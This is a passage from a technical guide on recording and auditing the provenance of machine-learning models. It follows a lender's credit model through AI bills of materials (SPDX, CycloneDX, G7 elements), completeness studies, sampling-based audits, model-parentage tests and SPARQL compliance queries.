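The leftover hash may still count as personal data. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* reports that under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. On that approach, the hash might be anonymous for another member of the ledger but personal for the lender if an old backup still held the row and salt. It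 is safer to put only the root on the ledger and keep the row hashes in a database, where the lender can delete them if it has to.

### Showing an auditor part of a record

M7's features, settings and data sources may be trade secrets. If only one regulator needs access, the simplest solution is often to let its staff read everything at the lender's offices. For a wider audience, the lender can publish the test report with its path. Readers who have the March root can then check that the report was in the tree without seeing D3 or the settings. The hidden items need salts here too, because anyone could guess a setting such as `max_depth` by trying a few numbers.

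Pocock gave Tribuo an option to replace confidential details with a hash, which works on the same principle. If the lender reveals the details later, the auditor can use the hash to check that they haven't changed. She can't assess the details from the hash alone, so she needs a legal or contractual right to see the originals, and the lender has to keep them.

With Laminator, the lender could prove M7's accuracy, or the share of women in its training data, without disclosing the model or the data. Zero-knowledge proofs can do something similar using only mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer, but they are slow. Duddu and colleagues cite a test in which training a simple logistic regression on 262,144 records for one epoch took 72 seconds, including the proof.

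The auditor should choose which properties the lender has to prove, because the lender could otherwise choose a program that checks only column names. A better program would take D3 and the prepared table as inputs and report whether any feature has the same value for everyone in a postcode. It would flag `area_default_rate` without showing the auditor any applications.

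## Passing records to other organisations as bills of materials

A regulator can demand the lender's evidence, but a customer usually gets only what the lender chooses to send. Suppose the lender licenses M7 to a credit union, which trains it further on its own loans and calls the result C1. The credit union can fully record its own data, code and approval, but it depends on the lender for records of everything earlier. If the lender sends only a model file labelled "credit, version 7", a backward search from C1 ends at M7.

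This can do damage. If the lender counts a loan as defaulted after three missed payments and the credit union after two, C1 has learned from two different definitions of default, and nobody at the credit union can tell. The lender would have the same problem if it built its next model on one from a public website. Long chains of models built on other models are common, and each company's record goes back only as far as its supplier's disclosure.

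A bill of materials is a standard form for such disclosures. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with details such as version, producer and licence. When someone finds a security flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs for every program that contains that library. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models, datasets and facts about training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces official support for the idea to 2023, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued that SBOMs should cover AI models and their data because AI is software.

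### SPDX and CycloneDX

Two formats are widely used: SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a software security foundation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations tend to prefer SPDX for licensing, provenance and governance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automating security checks.

Rajbahadur and colleagues helped write the AI and Dataset profiles that SPDX added in version 3.0, released in April 2024. A profile is a set of fields for one kind of item. The working group considered 103 fields and says it kept 36, although its totals for the two profiles, 20 and 18, add up to 38. The group put adoption ahead of completeness and made only 11 fields compulsory, so a valid SPDX file can contain very little about a model.

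CycloneDX has covered models since version 1.5, and OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* explains how to describe them in version 1.7. The main differences are these:

| Subject | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | AI profile, with fields for type, domain, limitations and energy use | A component with a "model card" attached |
| Dataset | Dataset profile, with fields for origin, collection, preprocessing and bias | A short entry in the model card, or a separate component |
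| Training and test data | Separate relationships, `trainedOn` and `testedOn` | One list for both |
| Training settings | A field for hyperparameters | Free-form properties |
| Parent model | A relationship between two models | A `pedigree` entry that lists ancestors |
| How someone made it | Build profile | Manufacturing information |

SPDX suits M7 slightly better because it separates training data from test data. CycloneDX's free-form properties have a reserved prefix, but suppliers choose many of the names after it. Searching for a setting across suppliers is therefore as unreliable as in plain PROV.

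Both formats are still changing. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports an increase from 59 to 76 relationship types. Version 3.1 became available for testing in January 2026, but SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) had listed no final release by 12 October. The lender should use a stable version and state which one in every file.

### An AIBOM for M7

This is a shortened CycloneDX entry for M7, with an abbreviated hash:

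```
{"bomFormat": "CycloneDX", "specVersion": "1.7", "version": 1,
 "metadata": {"component": {
   "type": "machine-learning-model",
   "bom-ref": "M7", "name": "credit", "version": "7",
   "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e61a..."}],
   "modelCard": {
     "modelParameters": {
       "approach": {"type": "supervised"},
       "task": "classification",
       "datasets": [{"ref": "D3_features"}, {"ref": "D4"}]},
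     "quantitativeAnalysis": {"performanceMetrics": [
       {"type": "accuracy on D4", "value": "0.88"}]},
     "properties": [
       {"name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:hyperparameter:max_depth",
        "value": "3"}]}}},
 "components": [
   {"type": "data", "bom-ref": "D4", "name": "Test table"},
   {"type": "data", "bom-ref": "D3_features", "name": "Prepared table",
    "pedigree": {"ancestors": [
      {"type": "data", "name": "D3, 40,000 loan applications"}]}}],
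 "compositions": [{"aggregate": "incomplete", "assemblies": ["M7"]}]}
```

The datasets are separate components. The guide recommends this for security and compliance because each dataset can then have its own history. The last line marks the list of M7's parts as incomplete. The credit union's entry for C1 would name M7 under `pedigree` and could link to this file.

Anyone who copies the guide's examples should check them first. The guide's text puts hyperparameters in the model card's own list of properties, as above, but its printed example puts them one level deeper. Another example gives the language model Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on a knowledge test, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72, which doesn't contain the score. A format check is unlikely to catch this mistake because the values are all ordinary numbers in the right fields.

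### What the inventory leaves out

M7's PROV graph had seven entities, four activities and two agents. The entry above keeps four entities (M7, D3, `D3_features` and D4) and drops all the activities and agents. The credit union therefore cannot check that different people trained and approved M7, or find out whether the faulty script at `4f2a9c1` produced it. Software also cannot determine from the `datasets` list that D4 was used only for testing, though a person might guess this from the label on the accuracy figure.

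The lender could restore part of this by describing R17 as a manufacturing step. The link from `area_default_rate` to `postcode` is harder to include, because neither format has a standard field for links between columns. It would have to go into a free-text description, which software cannot follow.

The word "dependency" can also mislead people who are used to PROV. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) defines it as a relationship in which one component is necessary for the operation of another. M7 needs scikit-learn to score an applicant, but it would still work if the lender deleted D3. D3 is therefore not a dependency of M7 under this definition, even though it shaped the model more than any other dataset.

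Some of the loss is deliberate, because the lender may not want to give a customer Beck's name or the path of its data files. The credit union's security software is also more likely to read CycloneDX than PROV. A reasonable compromise is to send the inventory with a link to the full PROV file and the file's hash. The lender can then restrict access to the file.

### The G7's minimum elements

Governments have begun to set out what an AIBOM should contain. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a general vision in June 2025, which BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) introduces. A detailed list followed on 12 May 2026, a date confirmed by Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. France's agency presents the list in ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*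 (2026). It has 50 elements in seven clusters, on top of those for ordinary software:

| Cluster | Elements | Example for M7 |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, date and signature of the AIBOM |
| System-level properties | 9 | Intended application: consumer lending |
| Models | 13 | Hash of the model file |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Origin of D3 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Libraries needed to run M7 |
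| Security properties | 4 | Access controls |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | System uptime |

The model elements are the name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash, hash algorithm, properties, inputs and outputs, training properties, licence and external references. Training properties cover the kind of learning, such as supervised learning or fine-tuning, and a link to documentation is enough to supply them.

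The dataset elements are the name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship and licence. The provenance element requires fairly detailed information about the data's sources, creator and collection method, and the steps used to process and label it. A lender that filled it in properly would have to explain what counts as a default, which the credit union needs to know.

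The guidance gives less attention to lineage, which it includes in the model's description with capabilities and known limitations. It suggests naming any model that the described model was fine-tuned or distilled from, and any known derivatives. A supplier could satisfy this with a sentence such as "adapted from an open model", which contains no identifier that software could search for. The metadata cluster has an element for relationships between software components, including derivation, and the credit union should use it to link C1 to M7 by identifier.

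The list is mainly for cybersecurity and has no separate element for a model's accuracy or for differences in its results between groups of people. An AIBOM for M7 could contain all 50 elements without any record that the model may treat neighbourhoods unfairly.

The guidance is voluntary. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with the parallel duties in the EU's AI Act, which will be binding. The agencies expect to revise the guidance as the technology changes. For now its main use is in purchasing, where a buyer can make the listed elements binding on a supplier by copying them into the contract.

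### Unknown and withheld facts

CISA and its partner agencies published their general minimum elements for SBOMs on 29 July 2026, replacing a US list from 2021. The new list has 17 data fields, nine about the SBOM itself and eight about each component. It also applies to AI software, but CISA added no fields specific to AI and refers readers to the G7 list. An SBOM may leave out files that are not code, so one for M7 could meet the minimum elements without listing D3.

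The accompanying rules on missing information are more useful here. When a required field has no value, the SBOM's author should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. If it is unclear who produced a component, the author should mark the component's provenance as unknown. An SBOM should also cover components of components, with no minimum depth, and can link to that information if the recipient can open the links.

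Two labels are not quite enough for a chain of suppliers. The credit union is the author of C1's AIBOM, so any fact it lacks about M7 is "unknown", whatever the reason. It should record the reason as well:

| Fact about M7 | Lender's answer | Entry in C1's AIBOM |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model file | `e61a` | `e61a` |
| Definition of a default | "Confidential" | Unknown; the lender withheld it on 4 May |
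| Origin of D4 | "We have no record" | Unknown, also to the lender |
| Earlier version behind M7, if any | No reply | Unknown; asked on 4 May |

Each reason calls for a different response. The credit union might get the definition by signing a confidentiality agreement. The lender never recorded D4's origin, so the credit union would have to test M7 on its own loans instead. It can also sometimes test a supplier's claim about a parent model by comparing the supplied model with that parent.

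### The completeness of public AIBOMs

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined how much a company can learn about models from Hugging Face. They started with 2,942,466 public models and kept 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran OWASP's AIBOM Generator on each, which reads the model's page and files and writes a CycloneDX file. They left gaps unfilled so they could measure them.

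The generator also scores each AIBOM out of 100. In each of five categories, it multiplies the share of fields present by a weight. It then adds the results and deducts 5% to 25% if too many important or critical fields are missing. The averages were:

| Category | Weight | Fields present | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100.00% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
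| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before deductions | 100 | | 57.00 |

The average final score was 54.31, close to what a 5% deduction from 57 would give. The required fields are things like the format's name and version, which the generator can fill in for any model. The facts that a buyer or auditor needs were much less common:

| Field | AIBOMs that contain it |
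|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, information about training, metrics | 0.00% |

The list of fields has no entry for a parent model, so the score does not measure lineage between models, and a copy could get full credit even if its original was not listed. Of the 269 models that shared the top score of 68.7, many were compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen.

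Documentation was better for models with a research paper. It named a dataset for 64.93% of them, compared with 35.35% of the rest. It included technical limitations for 49.04% of models with both a paper and a dataset, and for 7.16% of those with neither.

Erfan and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across tasks, but their figures show an exception among image classifiers with a named dataset. Limitations appeared for 13.78% of those with a paper and 43.10% of those without. Text generators made up 84% of the sample, so the overall figures mostly reflect them.

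Licences are an even less reliable sign of good documentation. Among models with both a paper and a dataset, 83.62% of the unlicensed ones listed limitations, compared with 37.02% of the licensed ones. This may be because many of the unlicensed models share a standard card, though the researchers don't examine that possibility.

### The generator's effect on the scores

These scores measure the generator as well as the publishers. The lowest score in the study was 46.6, which is exactly what a model gets if every category is at its lowest observed value:

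(20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5) × 0.95 ≈ 46.6

A publisher who documented almost nothing would still score about 46.6 out of 100, and the average model scored less than eight points higher. A buyer who takes a score of 54 to mean "half documented" would greatly overestimate how much was documented.

The fields at exactly 0% also suggest that the generator caused the gaps. It is hard to believe that none of the 97,940 fairly popular models stated its intended use. Erfan and colleagues collected evaluation metrics from Hugging Face's own metadata, yet the generator's metrics field was empty in every AIBOM. The generator probably does not look for these facts, or looks in the wrong place. Almost all the AIBOMs (99.99%) had a description, but all except 211 of the descriptions were only placeholders, which the generator presumably supplied.

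Licences, datasets and papers are filled in for some models but not others, so the generator can evidently find them when they are present in a form it recognises. Gaps in these fields are therefore better evidence of what publishers leave out. The earlier finding that few popular dataset cards describe their source data also suggests that publishers omit information, and it didn't depend on this generator.

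To separate the two causes, someone would have to read a sample of model pages and count the facts that the generator missed. The researchers inspected 100 AIBOMs, but they compared them only with the generator's own score reports. This confirms that they copied the scores correctly but doesn't test whether the generator read the pages correctly. They acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may have influenced the results.

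The study is therefore strong evidence that automatically generated AIBOMs lack most of what an auditor needs, but weaker evidence of how much publishers disclose. The lender should read a public model's page as well as its AIBOM before recording a fact as missing.

### AIGen and invented entries

A company that generates an AIBOM for its own model can use its internal logs too. Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, present a tool that combines MLflow's records with text from a language model and writes the result in SPDX 3.0. It works in five phases:

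1. It reads a configuration file that lists the project's sources and the fields to fill.
2. It loads a module for each source. There are modules for MLflow, GitHub, Kaggle and Hugging Face.
3. The modules collect the facts. The MLflow module copies settings and metrics directly, while the GitHub module gives scripts and documentation to a language model, which writes summaries.
4. It converts the results to SPDX.
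5. It checks the file and logs any missing required fields, but doesn't stop if it finds some.

Each field can have several modules in order of priority. If the first fails or finds nothing, AIGen tries the next. The lender could run the language model on its own computers, so it would not have to send its code to an outside service.

Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen on eight open-source projects, after adding MLflow to their training scripts. Of 124 fields, they rated 59% perfect and 32% good, which leaves about 11 fields with substantial gaps or factual errors. Settings and metrics copied from MLflow were consistently perfect, so the failures were probably concentrated in the generated text, where the success rate must have been lower than the overall 91%. The language model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, sometimes invented details or lost track of long files. A stronger language model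 would probably make fewer mistakes, but it still couldn't report facts missing from the files. Pepe and colleagues found that the files often didn't state the limitations of the model being documented.

The fallback between modules could make an invented entry look like a recorded one. Nobody logged the origin of D4, so the MLflow module would find nothing. If the lender had set the GitHub module as the next choice, the language model might read the test script and write "a held-out sample of 10,000 loan applications". Nothing in the script establishes this, although it might be true. The credit union would probably accept such a plausible description, but it would have asked about a blank field.

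Completeness scores that count filled fields add to the temptation to invent entries, because a false entry raises the score as much as a true one. A supplier who has to reach a minimum score can do so by generating text.

The lender can reduce the risk by deciding in advance which fields a language model may fill. The model can reasonably summarise what a script does, because Beck can compare the summary with the code. For the origin of data, the definition of a label or the name of an approver, AIGen should copy a recorded fact or mark the field as unknown. The lender should flag generated entries the same way as column links inferred from code, add the file and lines behind each one, and keep the flag until a named person has checked the entry.

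## Testing whether a record is complete and true

A false entry about the origin of D4 can pass every format check, and so can a valid hash of the wrong file. Suppose the lender uses 400 models, each with a record like M7's, and its internal auditor has to decide how far to rely on those records. She can start with quick automated tests on every record, then run slower ones on a sample.

### Missing records, broken links and changed files

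The auditor first checks that every deployed model has a record. She should list the deployed models from operating logs, where each entry should contain a model version, because the registry would omit any model that nobody registered. If the logs show scores from version 8 of `credit` but the fact store stops at version 7, someone put a model into service outside the normal process. This test misses models that never write to those logs, such as a formula that a branch manager copied into a spreadsheet. An almost empty record would also pass, so she should count blank fields too.

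Next, software follows every link and tries to open the artifact it points to. This exposes deleted datasets, commits removed from Git, and test reports that exist only on an old laptop. It doesn't detect an overwritten `applications.csv`, because the path still leads to a file. It also can't detect a link that nobody recorded, such as one from D4 to its source.

Comparing hashes detects the overwritten file but misses any file that was already wrong when someone first hashed it. It can also raise false alarms, for example after a lawful erasure from D3 or when the digest and the path refer to different tables, as in R17's log.

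### Comparing two captures

The fourth test compares what run-time capture recorded with what static extraction finds in the code. If R17 opened `branches.csv`, but that file does not appear in the script at `4f2a9c1`, Beck probably ran a version with edits he had not committed. The earlier tests would not detect this, because the commit exists and its hash is correct.

Many disagreements about columns will come from extractor errors. An extractor with about 93% recall per column, roughly Vamsa's level, would find all eleven of M7's source columns only 45% of the time (0.93^11) if its errors were independent. Someone has to read the code to settle each disagreement. Comparing only file names should produce fewer false alarms.

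Two captures can also agree but both be wrong. If a clerk deleted 500 awkward applications from D3 before the file reached the server, neither the log nor the code would show the deletion.

### Repeating a run

For the last test, someone other than Beck trains M7 again using only the record. This exposes gaps that are hard to notice by reading the record, such as a missing library version or a step that Beck did by hand. R17 took 42 seconds, so most of the work would be rebuilding the software environment. The test misses any error that the repeat reproduces, such as wrong labels in D3 or accuracy inflated by overlap between D3 and D4.

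Even with a perfect record, repeating the training may produce different weights. Many algorithms use random numbers, for example to shuffle the rows or choose a neural network's starting weights. Recording the seed, the number from which the software generates the others, makes those choices repeatable.

Rounding is harder to control. Computers store most decimals approximately, so the order of addition can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Processors that split a sum among many threads may add the parts in a different order each time, and training can magnify the difference over thousands of steps. If M7 consists of decision trees, as its `max_depth` setting suggests, a change in the last digit can decide which of two almost equally good splits the algorithm chooses, and everything below that split may then change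 too.

The auditor should therefore usually compare the models' scores and not their weights, and set the tolerance before she sees the result:

| Conditions of the repeat | Reasonable tolerance on D4 |
|---|---|
| Same seed, software and hardware, one thread | None: every applicant gets the same score |
| Same seed and software, different hardware or many threads | Tiny differences in scores, very few changed decisions |
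| Seed missing | Results within the range of several new runs |

For the last case, suppose she trains M7 ten times with different seeds, and accuracy on D4 ranges from 0.877 to 0.882. The recorded accuracy of 0.88 is consistent with these runs, but 0.90 would not be, because it would require 180 more correct decisions than the best run.

Accuracy alone is a weak check. Two models with an accuracy of 0.88 each make 1,200 mistakes on D4's 10,000 rows, and if none of those mistakes overlapped, their decisions would differ for 2,400 applicants. The auditor should also count how many decisions differ between the original and each repeat, and compare that with how many differ between the repeats themselves.

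### A sample of 60 records

Software can follow the links in all 400 records if it can log in to every system that holds an artifact. If it can't, an auditor can follow the links by hand in a random sample. Suppose the auditor draws 60 records and finds broken links in 3. The estimated rate is 5%, or 20 of the 400 models.

The usual textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.5% to 10.5%, and a negative rate is impossible. An exact method works better with so few faults. If *K* of the 400 records are faulty, the chance of finding exactly *x* of them in the sample is

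P(*x*) = C(*K*, *x*) × C(400 − *K*, 60 − *x*) / C(400, 60)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The auditor keeps every value of *K* that makes her result reasonably likely, rejecting those for which a count at least as high as 3, or at least as low, has a probability below 2.5%:

| Faulty records in total | Chance of the result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2% for three or more | Reject |
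| 5 | 2.6% for three or more | Keep |
| 53 | 2.5% for three or fewer | Keep |
| 54 | 2.2% for three or fewer | Reject |

The interval runs from 5 to 53 models, or about 1% to 13%. She can report that around 5% of records have broken links and that the true rate is probably no higher than 13%. If the lender's own limit is 15%, the sample supports a statement that the lender meets it, but if the limit is 5%, the sample can't show whether the lender does.

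At the same rate, about 17 of the 340 records outside the sample would also have broken links, so repairing only the three records would not be enough. Even a clean sample could have missed faulty records. If 18 records were faulty, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

All of this holds only if the 60 records were drawn at random. If Beck chose them, the calculation would not apply to the rest. If all three faults came from the credit-card team, the auditor would have good reason to check every record from that team, but not enough data to estimate the team's error rate.

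### Testing a declared parent from behaviour

The lender's auditor cannot repeat a supplier's training. Suppose the lender buys a language model to summarise applicants' letters, and the model's AIBOM lists a public model as its parent. Hashes cannot confirm the parentage because they stop matching after any change to the weights (*Training Leaves Traces*, 2026). Model provenance testing instead looks for similarities between the two models that survive such changes.

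Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that needs only the ability to send prompts to the models:

1. The tester samples short random prompts that have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, since almost any model would continue with "be".
2. The supplied model and the declared parent each predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The tester records how often they agree.
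3. The tester does the same with control models, which have similar abilities but are not ancestors of the supplied model.
4. A statistical test checks whether agreement with the parent is higher than agreement with every control, using stricter thresholds to allow for the number of comparisons.

If the supplied model agreed with its declared parent on 45% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 38%, the gap would be about 5.5 standard errors. That rules out luck in the choice of prompts, but the similarity could still have another cause, such as two companies training on much the same data.

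The researchers tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face. When the test had to find the parent itself, 90% to 95% of the links it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true ones. When someone had already named a parent, as a supplier does for an auditor, close to 100% of the links it confirmed were correct, and it found about the same share of the true ones as before. A pass is therefore strong evidence for the supplier's claim. A failure is weak evidence against it, because if 50 suppliers all named the right parent, 5 to 10 of them would still fail.

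Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it dropped to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which had a wider mix of specialised models. Sending more prompts increased recall but lowered precision, because the test began to detect faint similarities between unrelated models. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than many commercial models have, and the researchers did not test suppliers who deliberately disguise a model's origin. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) is more pessimistic and says that inferring lineage reliably from queries alone is still difficult.

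### Several possible parents

If the AIBOM names no parent, the auditor may have to compare the model with dozens of candidates, and each added comparison makes a false link more likely. If a test wrongly linked 5% of unrelated pairs and its errors were independent, comparing the model with 50 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false link 92% of the time.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by judging the candidates together. The method tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If so, it moves that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate passes. The aim is a short list that contains every true ancestor at a chosen confidence level.

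In a benchmark of 455 models, with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both ancestors in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 entries. The method cannot list an ancestor that is missing from the candidates, and its guarantee holds only as the number of prompts becomes very large. The main experiments used 100,000 prompts, compared with 3,000 in the earlier study.

The paper also reports that recall for REEF, an older method, fell to around 0.1 with 50 candidates. It defines recall as the share of derived models that a method detects, but attributes the fall to unrelated models that REEF wrongly flagged. Those errors would lower precision, not recall, so the figure is probably the share of unrelated models that REEF correctly left unflagged.

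### Testing a declared parent from weights

If the supplier provides the weights, the auditor can compare them directly with another model's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models started from separate random weights. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 public models, the test correctly identified every pair that was not independent, even when one model had been fine-tuned at length. This result is better than that of any prompt-based test, though it covers far fewer models. The main version of the test relies on assumptions about how developers built and trained the models. The paper also proposes a separate test for models that a supplier has altered to hide their origin.

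A weight test can show that two models are related without showing which came first. *Training Leaves Traces*, for example, describes its lineage score as symmetric, so the auditor would still need release dates. Weight tests are also unlikely to detect distillation, where a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, because the new model need not inherit any weights.

### What developers log and document

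A record can pass all five of the auditor's tests and still lack a fairness result, because nobody logged one. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied 85 GitHub projects with some connection to responsible AI, such as the use of libraries for measuring fairness or protecting privacy. They classified a random sample of 340 logging statements out of 2,937:

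| Content of the statement | Number |
|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging messages | 249 |
| Training settings | 48 |
| Model performance | 17 |
| Model weights | 15 |
| Unclear | 11 |
| Fairness, privacy or explanations | 0 |

As with the auditor's sample, finding none in 340 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The many debugging messages are not surprising, because the sample included 250 statements from Python's general logging library and only 22 from MLflow. The finding about fairness is more worrying, since many of these developers had chosen tools designed to measure such things. Only 22 of the 2,735 developers contacted for an accompanying survey replied.

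MLflow users also log training more than validation. *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues, 2026) examined 969 projects that used at least one of eight tools for managing machine learning work. Of the 400 that used MLflow, 189 used its training features and only 9 used its validation features. Only 24 projects ran any of the eight tools in GitHub's automated workflows, where a check could block a release if a record was incomplete. A regulated lender probably keeps better records than the average open-source project, but its auditor should still expect records of tests to be thinner than records of training.

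Nirujan and colleagues cite both studies in their review but give the size of the second as 53,925 repositories. That was the number before Zampetti and colleagues removed tutorials, projects with few users and code in other languages.

The review drew 29 of its 44 studies from 2,590 database records, 11 from following citations, and four from a search of recent conferences. The two reviewers often disagreed about what to include. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.43 on titles and abstracts and 0.28 on full texts, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled the conflicts by discussion, but another pair might have chosen a noticeably different set.

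The review's exact proportions therefore deserve little weight. Its finding that few studies follow a tool through long-term production use is more credible, because the selection rules favoured papers with detailed evidence. The review also warns that documentation written by hand after development diverges from the code.

### Prompts and planted errors

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tested whether a tool could help with both missing and outdated documentation. They examined 132 model documents and found that 18 of 22 recommended kinds of information appeared in fewer than half of them. They then built DocML, a notebook extension that shows a model card's sections beside the code, explains what belongs in each section and links it to the relevant code.

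In one study, sixteen people worked on a notebook whose model card contained three planted errors, about the library, the settings and a description of the data. Eight of them used DocML, and three of those eight added notes on ethics. Nobody in the other group did. But the DocML group corrected only 9 of its 24 errors (three per person), and the other group corrected 10. The sample was small, and because each task lasted only about 20 minutes, the study cannot show what people would do with more time. The results still suggest that prompts can make a record more complete without making it more accurate, and that a quick read by a colleague is a poor substitute for automatic comparison with the code.

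The lender can test its checks by planting errors in a copy of M7's record. The auditor could delete the test report, alter a row of D3, change `max_depth` from 3 to 4, and enter a false origin for D4. Following links should reveal the missing report, and comparing hashes should reveal the altered row. If the record is unsigned, comparing the recorded depth with the training script or repeating R17 should reveal the wrong value. The false origin would probably pass all five tests. To find it, the auditor would have to ask whoever extracted those 10,000 rows and see the query they used.

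## Running compliance checks on the records

Software can check a record against a rule once someone has written the rule as a query. Suppose the lender sets four rules for M7:

- `national_id` must not reach the model.
- `postcode` must not influence it.
- No application may be in both the training data and the test data.
- A validator other than the developer must have approved it.

The listing below shows the checks in SPARQL. `ASK` returns true if the graph contains the pattern. A slash joins two links into a path, and an asterisk means a link can repeat zero or more times. The lender has added some of its own terms. `ex:trainedOn` links M7 to the 11 columns of the prepared table, and `ex:describes` links a prepared row to the application it represents.

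```
# Identity number
ASK { ex:M7 ex:trainedOn/prov:wasDerivedFrom* ex:D3_national_id }

# Postcode
ASK { ex:M7 ex:trainedOn/prov:wasDerivedFrom* ex:D3_postcode }

# Overlap
ASK { ?row1 ex:rowOf ex:D3_features ; ex:describes ?application .
      ?row2 ex:rowOf ex:D4 ;          ex:describes ?application }

# Approval
ASK { ?approval a ex:Approval ; prov:used ex:M7 ;
                prov:wasAssociatedWith ?person .
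      ?person   a ex:Validator .
      FILTER NOT EXISTS { ex:R17 prov:wasAssociatedWith ?person } }
```

A result of true means that M7 fails the check for the identity number, the postcode or overlap, because the pattern in those checks is a violation. M7 passes the approval check when the result is true, because that pattern is what the rule requires.

| Rule | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity number | False | Pass: no column that M7 trained on leads to `national_id` |
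| Postcode | True | Fail: `area_default_rate` leads to `postcode` |
| Overlap | False | Unknown: no row of D4 has a link to an application |
| Approval | True | Pass: Adler approved M7 and Beck trained it |

The identity number passed a check that covers only the values in the columns. If the script had used `national_id` to remove duplicate applications, the number would have affected which rows M7 learned from, and no column link would show it.

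### The postcode rule

A simpler check would compare the names of M7's ten features with a list of banned columns. M7 would pass, because none of its features is called `postcode`. The lineage query fails M7 because it continues past the features to their sources. To find the feature responsible, the auditor can replace `ASK` with `SELECT`:

```
SELECT ?column WHERE {
  ex:M7    ex:trainedOn          ?column .
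  ?column  prov:wasDerivedFrom*  ex:D3_postcode .
}
```

This returns `area_default_rate`. The query chains several derivations, and PROV does not guarantee that such a chain is valid, so someone should confirm the path in the script. Here the script at `4f2a9c1` averages defaults by postcode, so the result is valid.

The query does not measure how strong the influence is. With 50 applicants in each postcode, the average can take only 51 values, so some of the 800 postcodes must have the same average, and M7 cannot distinguish between those that do. Two otherwise identical applicants can still get different scores because of where they live.

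Whoever wrote the rule has to decide whether "influence" includes an average like this. If it does, Beck should drop the feature and retrain. If it doesn't, the lender should write the exception into the rule, with a reason and a name, so that staff don't get used to ignoring a failed check. Even without the feature, M7 could pick up neighbourhood differences through income, and a lineage query would not detect that because nobody calculated income from the postcode.

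### A corrupt income column

The same links can be followed forwards, from data to the models trained on it. Suppose the application system stored monthly incomes as annual ones throughout June 2025. Like the Microsoft engineer with the corrupt log column, the lender needs to know which models were trained on the incorrect data. In this query, `?source` is the income column of one version of a dataset, and the dates are those of the first and last applications in that version.

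```
SELECT DISTINCT ?model ?column WHERE {
  ?source  ex:field ex:applications_income ;
           ex:from  ?first ;
           ex:to    ?last .
  FILTER (?first <= "2025-06-30"^^xsd:date &&
          ?last  >= "2025-06-01"^^xsd:date)
  ?column  prov:wasDerivedFrom*  ?source .
  ?model   ex:trainedOn          ?column .
}
```

Suppose D3 covers the 20 months from January 2024 to August 2025, with 2,000 applications a month, and three other models also use it.

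| Model | Training data | Column returned | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| M7 | D3 | `income` | Review |
| Version 6 of `credit` | Applications from 2022 and 2023 | None | None |
| Card limits | D3 | `loan_to_income` | Review |
| Fraud | D3, without income | None | None |
| Debt collection | D3, columns not recorded | None | Review until someone finds out the columns |
| C1, the credit union's model | M7 and the credit union's own loans | None, because the lender has no record of C1 | Notify the credit union |

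If the records linked only whole datasets, the lender would have had to review the fraud model too. The query misses the debt-collection model because that model has no column links, so the lender also needs a list of models without them. The lender should also check test data. The record has no dates for D4, and if D4 contains applications from June 2025, M7's accuracy of 0.88 partly reflects wrong incomes.

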